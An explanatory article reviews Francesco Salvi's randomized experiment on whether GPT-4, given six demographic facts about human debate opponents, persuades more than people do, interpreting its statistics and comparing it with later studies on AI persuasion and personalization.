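# Francesco Salvi's experiment on personalized GPT-4 as a debater

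## Who is Francesco Salvi, and how did the GPT-4 debate experiment work?

A randomized experiment published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 had people debate either another person or GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. When GPT-4 had six facts about the people it debated, they were more likely to end up closer to their opponent's side than people who debated a human. Without those facts, GPT-4 had no reliable advantage over a human opponent.

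Francesco Salvi, the lead author, is a computer scientist who studies the effects of AI on society, especially persuasion. He took his first degree in physics at the University of Bologna, then a master's at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, where he worked with Robert West in the Data Science Lab. During his studies he was a visiting fellow at the Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), a research institute in Trento, Italy. In September 2025 he started a doctorate at Princeton University under Manoel Horta Ribeiro. His three coauthors on the debate study were West, Horta Ribeiro (who took his own doctorate in West's lab) and Riccardo Gallotti of FBK. Salvi has continued to study persuasion, most recently in experiments on AI shopping assistants (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*).

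### The gap in earlier research

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. In the experiment, persuasion means a change in a person's stated opinion towards the side their opponent argued. Personalization means giving the persuader facts about the person addressed, so that it can tailor its arguments to them, and microtargeting is personalization on a large scale, as in political or commercial campaigns. Campaigns used microtargeting long before LLMs existed, but it was expensive to profile people and write a different message for each kind of person, and LLMs make the writing nearly free.

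By 2023, a fair amount of research had examined whether LLMs could persuade people. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) reviewed it in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* and found that most of it compared single pieces of writing. Bai and colleagues (2023) showed people messages on policy issues written by humans or by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, and found them about equally persuasive. Karinshak and colleagues (2023) found that people preferred GPT-3's pro-vaccination messages to human ones. Readers in studies like these can't reply, whereas companies train chatbots for conversation. Slonim and colleagues presented an autonomous debating system in 2021, but it performed worse than expert human debaters.

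Earlier results on personalization disagreed. Hackenburg and Margetts (2023) put people's demographic and political details into GPT-4's instructions and found the resulting messages persuasive, but no more so than untailored ones. Matz and colleagues (2023) found a clear benefit from tailoring messages to psychological profiles, and Simchon and colleagues (2024) found a slight one for political advertisements. Salvi wanted to compare humans and an LLM in live argument, with and without personal data on each side, which nobody had done. He told Dolan (2025), in *Scientists demonstrate that “AI’s superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality”*, that he had become curious about "whether machines could actually out-argue real people" and how much personalization might add to their influence.

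### One debate from start to finish

Salvi and his colleagues recruited adults in the United States between December 2023 and February 2024 through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for money. Each person could debate only once and received £2.50 ($3.15). The median completion time was 16 minutes, so the pay came to about £9.40 an hour.

Each participant first completed a short survey alone, giving their gender, age, ethnicity, education level, employment status and political affiliation. These six answers were the only personal data in the experiment. In EPFL's *AI’s new power of persuasion*, West called them "scant" and a mere proxy for what a model could learn about someone from social media.

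Every five minutes the debate website took everyone who had finished the survey and drew an opponent, a topic and a side for each of them at random. The side was either PRO (in favor of the proposition) or CON (against it). The participant then had one minute to rate agreement with the proposition on a scale from 1 to 5, and to rate how much they had thought about it before. They gave these ratings before they learned which side they would argue. The debate itself followed a cut-down version of the format in academic debating competitions:

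- an opening, in which each debater had four minutes to set out the main arguments for their side;
- a rebuttal of three minutes, in reply to the other debater's opening;
- a conclusion, also of three minutes, for answering the rebuttal or restating the case.

Afterwards the participant rated the proposition again and guessed whether the opponent had been a human or an AI. The researchers revealed which it was only after that.

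Participants were assigned sides regardless of their beliefs, so many had to argue for a position they did not hold. The researchers needed this to identify cause and effect, since people who choose their own side differ in other ways too. But a human arguing against their own convictions may argue badly, while GPT-4 has no such handicap, which would make the contest unfair. Salvi and colleagues checked for this in the debates between two humans, where a handicap would have made opponents who believed in their assigned side more persuasive. The estimate pointed the other way and was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). That is some reassurance, though a null result from 150 debates can't rule out a modest handicap.

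### The instructions to GPT-4

The experiment used gpt-4-0613, the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in June 2023. The researchers told it to pretend to be in an online debate, gave it the topic and its side, and asked for an opening argument of one or two sentences. The rebuttal and conclusion had the same limit, and the prompt for each included what the participant had just written. The researchers also told GPT-4 to leave out greetings such as "Ladies and gentlemen" and not to address its opponent directly unless the opponent did so first.

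In the personalized version, the opening prompt also listed the participant's six survey answers, with the word "important!" next to political orientation. GPT-4's instructions were to use the information "astutely" to craft arguments more likely to persuade this opponent, and never to mention any of the characteristics or reveal that it had this information. The prompt gave no advice on how to tailor the arguments.

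The basic prompt asks GPT-4 to argue a side but doesn't ask it to change the opponent's mind. The request to "persuade and convince" appears only in the passage with the personal data. The personalized version therefore had both the six facts and an explicit goal of persuading, and the experiment can't fully separate their effects. The facts may well account for the whole difference in results, but giving both versions the same goal would have been a cleaner test.

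Human debaters in the corresponding condition saw the same six facts about their opponent, but got no extra time to read them or think about how to use them. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation.

### How 60 topics became 30

The researchers wanted propositions that anyone could understand and argue on either side without looking things up. They collected 60 candidates from debating websites and practice lists, leaving out questions such as whether the US Senate should keep the filibuster (too technical) and whether human activity is the main cause of climate change (impossible to argue without data). In November 2023, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, scored each candidate from 1 to 5 for how much they agreed with it, how much they knew about it and how easy it would be to debate. To catch inattentive workers, the researchers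 included the question "Should people work twenty months per year?" and discarded the answers of anyone who didn't disagree.

They first dropped the 10 of the 60 topics on which the workers agreed most, and then the 20 that the workers thought hardest to debate. They sorted the remaining 30 into low, medium and high groups of ten by opinion strength, which is the average distance of the workers' answers from 3, the neutral point on the 1-to-5 scale. The low group includes "Should the Penny Stay in Circulation?" (0.88), the medium group includes "Should Animals Be Used For Scientific Research?" (1.10), and the high group includes "Should Colleges Consider Race as a Factor in Admissions to Ensure Diversity?" (1.22).

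The group names overstate the differences in opinion strength. The scale could run from 0 to 2, but the whole medium group lies between 1.00 and 1.13, and the high group starts at 1.15. Each average comes from at most 20 workers. Surprisingly, abortion and the death penalty are both in the *low* group; on abortion, most workers answered 2 or 4, and hardly any chose either end of the answer scale. Salvi and colleagues found that the groups matched very poorly with the strength of the debaters' own initial opinions. "High opinion strength" is therefore best read as describing how a small panel of workers answered in November 2023.

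### Twelve conditions, 600 debates, 900 people

The design crosses three factors, giving 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 conditions: the opponent (human or GPT-4), the opponent's access to the survey answers (yes or no), and the topic group (low, medium or high). Each of the four combinations of opponent and access has five debates on each of the 30 topics, which makes 50 debates per condition and 600 in total. People who refer to the study's "four conditions" are ignoring the topic groups.

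| Condition | Debates | People | Whose ratings count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human–Human | 150 | 300 | both debaters |
| Human–AI | 150 | 150 | the human |
| Human–Human (personalized) | 150 | 300 | only the debater whose survey answers the opponent saw |
| Human–AI (personalized) | 150 | 150 | the human |
| Total | 600 | 900 | |

The last column follows from the study's purpose. In a personalized debate between two humans, the person who has the other's data acts as the persuader, as GPT-4 does in other debates, so the analysis excludes that person's own change of opinion. The 900 people therefore yield 750 pairs of ratings.

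Participants were not allowed to use an LLM themselves, because answers pasted from ChatGPT would not be a human debater's arguments. The researchers read every debate and discarded those with clear signs of LLM use or plagiarism. They excluded 33 debates in all.

### Turning ratings into persuasion

Raw ratings measured agreement with the proposition, so a higher number favored the opponent only when the opponent argued PRO. The researchers therefore converted all ratings to agreement with the *opponent's* side. If the participant argued CON, the opponent argued PRO, and the rating stayed the same. If the participant argued PRO, the rating was subtracted from 6, so 5 became 1, 4 became 2, and 3 stayed the same.

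Suppose a participant has to argue that the penny should stay in circulation. She rates the proposition 4 before the debate and 3 after it. Because her opponent argued for abolishing the penny, her ratings are converted to 6 − 4 = 2 before and 6 − 3 = 3 after, a one-point move towards her opponent. If she had argued CON and moved from 2 to 3, the result would be the same without any conversion. The method assumes that rating a proposition 4 is the same as rating its opposite 2, which seems harmless for yes-or-no questions like these.

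If she instead dislikes the penny, rates it 2, and still has to argue for keeping it, her converted score starts at 4. Her opponent is arguing for what she already thinks, and so has only one point left to gain. Assigning sides at random makes such cases common, so the statistical model accounts for each person's first rating when comparing the conditions.

### From preprint to journal

Salvi and his colleagues posted *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* as a preprint, a paper made public before a journal has reviewed it, on 21 March 2024. At that point it covered 820 people. Three of the four conditions had their 150 debates, but Human–Human (personalized) had only 110, and the team was still collecting the other 40. The main result was that personalized GPT-4 raised the odds of higher agreement with the opponent by 81.7% compared with a human opponent who had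 no personal data. (The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not.)

*Nature Human Behaviour* accepted the paper in March 2025, published it online that May, and included it in the August issue. The journal version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), completes the fourth condition by adding the 40 missing debates, with 80 more people. Its main figure is 81.2%, nearly the same as in the preprint. That figure compares two conditions that were already complete in the preprint, so the later debates could affect it only indirectly, through the parts of the statistical model that all the conditions share. The journal figure is therefore not an independent confirmation of the preprint figure.

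The researchers had preregistered the study, meaning they filed a public, dated record of the design and planned analysis before collecting the data. Preregistration makes it harder to try many analyses and report the one that worked. They registered a 3 × 3 design with nine conditions but ran a study with twelve, equivalent to adding one kind of opponent across the three topic groups. The preprint's description of the design as "entirely pre-registered" was therefore too strong.

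The data and code are public, so other researchers can check the analysis. *DebateGPT*, an entry in the software catalogue of EPFL's Center for Digital Trust (C4DT), lists scripts for processing the debates, measuring features of their language and running the statistics.

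## What did the experiment find, and what do its numbers mean?

The table compares the other three conditions in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* with Human–Human. The last column shows what percentage of people would end above some level of agreement in each condition if 30% would do so after a Human–Human debate.

| Condition | Change in odds | 95% interval | P | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
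| Human–AI (personalized) | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | < 0.01 | 44% |
| Human–AI | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 0.30 | 34% |
| Human–Human (personalized) | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 0.38 | 27% |

A 95% interval is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. P is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two conditions had the same true effect. By convention, a result is statistically significant when P is below 0.05.

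The intervals are wide, which matters most for the two non-significant rows. The paper describes GPT-4 without personal data as "on par" with human opponents. The interval is consistent with that, but also with a modest disadvantage or an advantage nearly as big as the estimate for personalized GPT-4, and the experiment was too small to tell these apart. Humans with personal data did slightly worse than humans without it, which Salvi explained to Dolan by saying that most people don't know how to tailor arguments on the fly. He may be right, but the data are also consistent with personal data helping humans slightly. The gap between GPT-4's +81.2% with personal data and +21.9% without it doesn't establish that the six facts made it more persuasive, because the direct comparison of the two versions is not significant (P = 0.07), as Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged in *Author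 Correction* (2026).

### What the regression compares

The outcome is each participant's final rating, converted to agreement with the opponent's side on the 1-to-5 scale. Averaging these ratings would treat the step from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" as equal to the step from "disagree" to neutral, and nobody knows whether it is. Salvi and his colleagues used an ordinal regression instead, which relies only on the order of the answers. It cuts the scale in four places, after 1, 2, 3 and 4, and at each cut *a* it models the odds that the final rating falls above the cut. In simplified form:

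log [ P(rating ≤ a) / P(rating > a) ] = β(a) + γ(a) × starting rating − β(condition)

The first term on the right sets how common ratings of *a* or lower are in Human–Human debates, and the second adjusts for the person's initial rating. The third is the effect of the condition, which is about 0.594 for personalized GPT-4. This gives an odds ratio of e^0.594 ≈ 1.812, reported as "+81.2%".

Among people who gave the same rating before their debates, the odds of ending above any given level of agreement with the opponent were 1.81 times as high for those who debated personalized GPT-4 as for those who debated a human.

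The model has a single number for each condition, so it assumes that GPT-4 multiplies the odds by the same factor at all four cuts. The preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, reports a standard test of this assumption. The test found no significant violation for any condition, although Human–Human (personalized) came close (P = 0.06). The starting ratings did violate the assumption, so the model lets their effect vary from cut to cut, which makes it a "partial" proportional odds model.

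### Why +81.2% is not "81% more likely"

Suppose that 30% of people would end above some level of agreement after debating a human. The odds are 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43. Multiplying by 1.812 gives odds of 0.78, which is a chance of 0.78 / 1.78, or about 44%. If the chance starts at 50%, the odds go from 1 to 1.812 and the chance rises to about 64%.

Both examples show a gain of about 14 percentage points. "81% more likely" would mean a much larger gain, from 30% to 54% or from 50% to 91%. If we replace 1.812 with the ends of its 95% interval, the 30% rises to 35% at the low end and 53% at the high end.

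### Where 64.4% comes from

The paper also reports that personalized GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, "given that they were not equally persuasive". This is the odds ratio of 1.812 converted to a probability, because 1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644.

If someone who debated personalized GPT-4 were paired with someone who debated a human, then, leaving out ties, the person who debated GPT-4 would have ended up agreeing more with their opponent 64.4% of the time. The pairs are hypothetical because each participant had only one debate.

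The formula would be exact if the outcome had only two values, such as agreeing or not agreeing. Let *p* be the chance that a person agrees after debating GPT-4 and *q* the chance after debating a human. In a pair with one person from each group, GPT-4 wins if only the person who debated it agrees, which has probability p(1 − q). The human wins if only the other person agrees, which has probability q(1 − p). The first probability divided by the second is the odds ratio, so GPT-4 would win 1.812 pairs for every one that the human wins.

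The formula is only approximate because there are just five possible ratings, which also makes ties common. A rough check using the preprint's coefficients, for two people who both start at neutral, puts GPT-4 ahead in about 41% of pairs and the human ahead in about 24%, with the remaining 35% tied. When ties are excluded, GPT-4's share is 62%, close to the published figure.

The 64.4% is the share of contests the AI won, not an increase in persuasiveness. Many reports got this wrong. Gizmodo's *AI gets really good at debating when it knows who you are* called the AI "64.4% more persuasive than human opponents", and the summary in Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?* made the same mistake with a rounded number.

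Dropping the condition about ties is a subtler error. The press release from Springer Nature, the journal's publisher, made it with the phrase "64% of the time", and so did the later article *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*. Salvi made it himself when he told Dolan that GPT-4 could be more persuasive than real people "about 64% of the time". He called this "a landslide", which is too strong if about a third of comparisons end in a tie.

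### Much of the advantage is an avoided backfire

Odds ratios compare one group with another, so they don't show which way opinions moved, but the raw changes in the preprint do. On average, people who debated a human with no personal data about them moved 0.22 points away from their opponent's side, while people who debated personalized GPT-4 moved 0.14 points towards it. People in the other two conditions also moved away on average. The shift must have been very close to zero for GPT-4 without personal data, because the averages in the journal paper imply that the two GPT-4 groups combined moved about 0.06 points towards their opponent's side.

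The difference between −0.22 and +0.14 is 0.36 points. The journal paper reports the same figure from a simple linear regression, with a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.60. This is a modest effect on a scale from 1 to 5, equivalent to about one person in three moving one point further than they would have against a human.

Well over half of the 0.36-point difference comes from people hardening their views against human opponents, which didn't happen against GPT-4. The rest is an average movement of 0.14 points toward GPT-4's side, and the evidence for that movement is weaker than the evidence for the hardening. Individual changes varied a lot (the standard deviation was 1.18), so with 150 people the margin of error is about 0.19 points either way, and an average change of zero is still plausible.

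The "backfire" in this experiment was a drift towards the side the researchers had assigned to participants, though the word suggests people defending what they already believed. People assigned to defend the penny, for example, ended up slightly more in favour of keeping it, on average. Salvi and his colleagues suspect that the format is partly responsible, since participants wrote their own opening before reading their opponent's and may have persuaded themselves. They cite earlier research in which opinions hardened after people expressed them or met with disagreement.

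If that is right, participants were persuading themselves while every opponent worked against them, and human opponents may have had some success too. People who argued their side with no opponent might have moved by more than 0.22. The experiment had no such condition, so the raw averages show how the opponents compare, but not how much any of them persuaded participants.

### Topics, starting opinions and politics

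The main result combines all 30 topics. Salvi and his colleagues also ran a separate regression for each group of ten topics, grouped by opinion strength. Personalized GPT-4 kept a strong advantage over Human–Human on low- and medium-strength topics. On high-strength topics, the estimate was +64.2%, which was not significant (interval −14.7% to +216.1%, P = 0.14). The other two conditions didn't differ significantly from Human–Human in any group.

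The numbers don't show that AI persuasion fails where opinions are strong, though Dolan linked the result to research on how hard it is to sway people with strong views. The estimate of +64.2% is not much below +81.2%, and its interval includes +81.2% and far larger effects. Each group has only a third of the debates, which widens every interval. The groups also differ little in opinion strength.

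In the preregistered analysis, which followed the original 3 × 3 plan without Human–Human (personalized), the effect of personalized GPT-4 was significant in all three groups. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* describes the two analyses as consistent, which is true of the overall pattern. On high-strength topics, though, the effect was significant only in the preregistered analysis. A finding that depends on the choice of analysis is weak evidence either way, but the preregistered analysis is the better choice for the main test because the researchers fixed its plan in advance.

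Participants' starting opinions were more informative than the topic groups in the preprint's analysis of what made people change their rating in either direction. Those who began with a moderate opinion (2 or 4) had 73.3% higher odds of changing than those who began at neutral, while those who began at the extremes changed about as often as the neutral ones. Participants changed their ratings much less on topics that the Mechanical Turk workers had said they knew well. Debating personalized GPT-4 raised the odds of a change by about half (P = 0.04), and the topic group made no detectable difference.

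Republicans had 60% higher odds than Democrats of moving towards their opponent (P = 0.02), counting human and AI opponents together. This result deserves little weight because it was the only significant one among 25 demographic comparisons, and on average about one in 25 will be significant by luck alone.

Humans may have argued badly for sides they didn't believe in, so Salvi and his colleagues also checked the results using only opponents whose own opinion matched their assigned side. Personalized GPT-4 still had an advantage over humans, of +122.8%, but the interval, from +6.2% to +367.3%, is too wide to say much about its size.

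### How the two sides argued

GPT-4 and the human debaters wrote very differently. Salvi and his colleagues measured this with LIWC-22, a program that counts words in linguistic and psychological categories, and with a readability score based on the length of words and sentences. GPT-4's arguments scored much higher on analytical thinking and were harder to read. People wrote more, in simpler language, and used "I" and "you" more often. Using a second program, which classifies the social content of sentences, the researchers found more factual knowledge in GPT-4's openings and more appeals to similarity and expressions of support and trust in the human ones. People also told more stories.

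The instructions to GPT-4 produced some of these differences. The limit of one or two sentences per stage kept its arguments short, and the rule against addressing its opponent first made "you" rare. The sentence limit may also have made its text harder to read, because fitting an argument into two sentences tends to make them long. The contrast therefore describes GPT-4 under this prompt, and a request for warmth and anecdotes might have changed it considerably.

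A difference in style also does not show what persuaded people. GPT-4 may have done well because of its analytical tone or despite it. The amount of information is unlikely to explain the result, since the texts were so short, although Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, attribute the advantage of newer systems to the larger amount of information they supply.

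On all these measures, GPT-4 wrote in much the same style with the six personal facts as without them, and so did the humans. Salvi and his colleagues guess that personalization instead changed which issues GPT-4 raised. Salvi told Dolan, for example, that in debates on whether the government should pay every citizen a basic income, GPT-4 presented the policy to Republicans as a source of economic growth and innovation, and to Democrats as a way to reduce inequality.

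The guess is reasonable, because a switch from growth to inequality would hardly affect measures of tone and pronouns. But one would also expect unchanged style if the personal data had no effect on persuasion. The basic-income example shows that GPT-4 tailored its case. It doesn't show whether Republicans found the growth argument more convincing than the one GPT-4 would otherwise have made, and Salvi and his colleagues call the exact process "a very open question".

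### Did people know they were debating an AI?

At the end of the debate, 75% of those who had faced GPT-4 correctly guessed that their opponent was an AI. Among those who had faced a human, 52% guessed correctly, about the rate expected by chance. Participants tended to take easy-to-read text for human writing, which helps explain how they recognized GPT-4.

Participants who believed their opponent was an AI had 37.4% greater odds of agreeing more with their opponent after the debate than those who believed they had faced a human (95% interval +3.0% to +83.3%, P = 0.03). The pattern appears even in debates where every opponent was human. There, people who thought they were facing an AI moved an average of 0.10 points away from their opponent, compared with 0.29 points for those who thought they were facing a human.

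This is a correlation, and Salvi and his colleagues suggest two explanations that differ on which came first, the belief or the persuasion. People may find it easier to concede a point when they believe they aren't losing to a person. Or people who read unusually good arguments may have decided that a machine must have written them, in which case the persuasion came first.

Later experiments varied whether people believed they were talking to an AI. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to a chatbot and others that they were talking to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to argue against the person's initial position. Participants who thought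 they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade, and many described its position as fixed in advance, so Tomaino concludes that they saw little point in arguing with it.

People can therefore be easier to persuade when they believe they are facing an AI. It is less clear how far this applies to Salvi's debates, because the format required everyone to argue back in three timed rounds, whereas Tomaino's participants could leave a point unanswered.

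The belief can explain only a small part of GPT-4's advantage. Among people who faced GPT-4, 75% held the belief, compared with 48% of those who faced a human. Even if the whole 37.4% were an effect of the belief, that gap of 27 percentage points would raise the odds by only about 9%. When the regression in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* takes people's guesses into account, the effect of personalized GPT-4 falls only from +81.2% to +70.2% (95% interval +17.8% to +146.0%). That adjustment is imperfect, since people guessed after the debate, which may have shaped their guesses.

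## Has later research confirmed that AI out-persuades people and that personal data helps it?

Later research supports the claim that AI out-persuades people, at least in text conversations. In newer experiments, AI systems persuaded people more than paid, expert and professional human opponents did. There is less support for the claim that personal data makes AI more persuasive. A study with 76,977 participants found only a very small benefit.

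### Were the human opponents too weak?

Salvi's participants often had to argue for a side they didn't believe in, but personalized GPT-4 kept its advantage when the researchers counted only human opponents who agreed with the side they argued. The researchers also added opponents' own opinions to the main regression and found no significant effect (P = 0.22). They took this to suggest that people can play an assigned role "with great credibility", but a non-significant result isn't enough to show that.

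People who were given personal data about their opponent also had no extra time to use it. This seriously weakens any claim that GPT-4 uses personal data better than people do, but it matters less for the main figure of +81.2%, because the humans in that comparison had no personal data.

The human debaters were also crowd workers. The researchers told them to be as persuasive as possible but paid them the same whether or not they persuaded anyone. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* recommends testing AI against competitive debaters, political campaigners and professional communicators. Other researchers have since tested it against debaters and canvassers.

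Finally, the setting was artificial. Two strangers exchanged anonymous text in fixed rounds, and both knew they were in an experiment. Salvi and his colleagues ran no check that answers this objection. They call the study a proof of concept, not "a realistic evaluation" of language models' persuasiveness "in the wild".

### Paying people to persuade

Salvi helped lead an experiment that gave human persuaders the missing reward. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, recruited 1,242 people for a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either another participant or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and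 human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer the persuader had argued for.

The table shows how often quiz takers chose the persuader's answer. All three differences are statistically significant.

| Persuader argued for | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Paid humans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either answer (all questions) | 67.5% | 59.9% | 7.6 pp |
| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 pp |
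| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 pp |

The top row understates the difference between the two persuaders. A quiz taker who ignored the persuader would still have chosen the persuader's answer about half the time, because the software was equally likely to assign the persuader a right or wrong answer. Relative to that 50% baseline, Claude shifted about 17 answers in 100 and the humans about 10.

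Claude's influence faded during the quiz. Its lead over humans was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each later question, while the humans' influence held steady. The decline was significant only where Claude argued for wrong answers. Quiz takers who stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it followed Claude less often afterwards (60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%). Liu and colleagues infer that people learned to discount an unreliable persuader. Salvi's experiment could not have detected such an effect, because each person debated only once.

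The reward may not have made the human persuaders try very hard. They wrote an average of 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. The result also depended on the model. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 62.6% of the time, compared with 59.3% for human persuaders on the same types of question (P = 0.07). The human figure came from the first experiment because the follow-up had no human persuaders.

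### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran a much harder test in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The paper is the latest version, under a new title, of the study cited earlier on how much information AI systems supply. It covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in four experiments, which used models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI as the AI persuaders.

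Three of the experiments dealt with political opinions. Participants rated a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. The researchers measured each effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
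|---|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Top crowd workers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

Elite debaters had nearly twice the effect of random crowd workers, so the objection to Salvi's use of crowd workers was fair. But AI also beat the debaters, who included four world champions, even though they chose the topics and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing. They also competed for prizes of up to £1,000 and earned a bonus for each conversation based on how they did relative to the AI. The best of 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI.

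The researchers then tried to close the gap by coaching 43 of the debaters. A practice tool let them argue with the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 50% more checkable factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 points, which was not significant.

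Limiting the AI to roughly the length and speed of human replies worked much better. It normally wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters had averaged 54 words in 95 seconds. Under these limits, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to +1.6), and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

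This may help explain why GPT-4, which Salvi limited to one or two sentences per round, had no reliable advantage over human opponents when it had no personal data. The comparison is loose because GPT-4 is an older model and its opponents were ordinary crowd workers.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues conclude that AI out-persuades people by supplying more information. Liu and colleagues had suggested that Claude's advantage came partly from its air of conviction, because it used more words such as "completely" and "totally". But the AI persuaders in Hackenburg and Wagner's later study used such words less than people did and still won, which is evidence against conviction as a general explanation. The evidence for information is stronger but not conclusive. The limit on the AI changed its speed, the length of its messages and the number of its claims all at once, so it's unclear which of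 them mattered.

The fourth experiment measured behavior. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control group, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence.

Most of the change in political opinions did not last. Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

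These experiments resolve the objections about skill and motivation, but they only partly resolve the one about the artificial setting. Although the conversations were freer than Salvi's debates, they still took place in text between strangers, with participants who had signed up for paid research. A canvasser may do better in person, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that AI's lead over strangers may not extend to people the listener already knows and trusts.

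*This House Debates AI* (2026) examines a different task, winning formal debates in front of judges. A language model debated human experts, with five raters for each debate. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth out of 21 debaters on average score. Raters generally gave it higher marks than humans for clarity and confidence, but about the same for evidence and convincingness.

### Why a review of earlier studies found a tie

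Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel's *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no significant difference in persuasiveness between LLMs and humans. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favor of LLMs, with a narrow 95% interval from −0.05 to +0.09. At first sight, this contradicts the results above.

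The average combines very different studies, though. Of its 12 comparisons, seven used single written messages instead of conversations, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. It includes Salvi's debates and the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet against paid persuaders, but the search for studies ended in May 2025, before any of the experiments with champion debaters. The results also varied far more between studies than chance would explain.

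Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the variation with a model that included the LLM, the subject matter and the format. In that model, LLMs did better relative to people in conversations than in single messages, which fits the later research. But they warn that 12 comparisons are very few for a model with so many factors. The model also implies that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, which is a good reason to distrust it. The review is best read as a summary of older systems, mostly writing single messages, and its finding of rough parity is believable for those systems.

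### What Salvi's experiment shows about personal data

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* originally reported P = 0.04 for the direct comparison of GPT-4 with and without personal data, and said that personalized GPT-4 "strongly outperforms" the ordinary version. The corrected figure is P = 0.07.

The evidence that personal data helps was weak even before the correction. Dividing the two published odds ratios (1.812 / 1.219) gives odds about 49% higher with personal data than without it. With P = 0.07, the 95% interval for that estimate runs from roughly −3% to +130%, so the benefit could be large or absent.

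Salvi and his colleagues also wrote that GPT-4 used personal information "far more effectively than humans". That claim needs a separate test of whether GPT-4 gained more from the data than people did, and the paper's main text doesn't report one. A rough calculation from the published estimates gives P ≈ 0.05, which is borderline significant. Part of the difference in gains comes from humans doing slightly worse with the data than without it.

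### Larger tests of personalization

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study to test personalization, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 UK adults chat with one of 19 LLMs about one of 707 political issues, and measured their opinions on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after.

They tried three kinds of personalization. The simplest added the person's initial rating and their written explanation of it to the model's instructions. The second trained models on earlier conversations, together with this information and nine demographic and political facts about each person. In the third, a separate model used the same information to pick the most promising of several possible replies.

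On average, personalization added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no personalization method added more than one point in any experiment. The benefit is probably real but very small. Telling the models to use facts and evidence, rather than just to be as persuasive as possible, raised their effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so the gain from personalization was about the same as that from one or two extra claims.

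In the earlier studies of single messages, Matz and colleagues and Simchon and colleagues found that tailoring messages to psychological traits made them more persuasive, while Hackenburg and Margetts found no gain from tailoring them to demographic and political details. Psychological profiles may therefore be more useful than demographic facts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* doesn't settle this, because its models had people's opinions, reasons and demographics but no personality scores. The meta-analysis doesn't settle it either, because Salvi's was the only one of its seven studies to use personalization.

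### Why the results might differ

The *Levers* models had more personal data than Salvi's GPT-4 did, including people's own reasons for their views on the issue under discussion. If six demographic facts were enough to produce a large benefit, this information should have produced one too.

The short replies are a more promising explanation. GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences per round, which left room for a single line of argument, and information about whether its opponent was a Republican or a Democrat could help it pick a good one. This choice matters less for a model that makes 25 or more claims in a conversation, because some of them are likely to appeal to almost anyone. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues mention this as one possible reason why making more claims is more persuasive.

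The debate format may have mattered as well. In an ordinary chat, people say what they think, so a model can adapt to them without data in advance. Salvi's participants argued for randomly assigned sides, so what they wrote was a poor guide to their real opinions. Their political affiliation may have given GPT-4 information that it could not have got from the debate itself.

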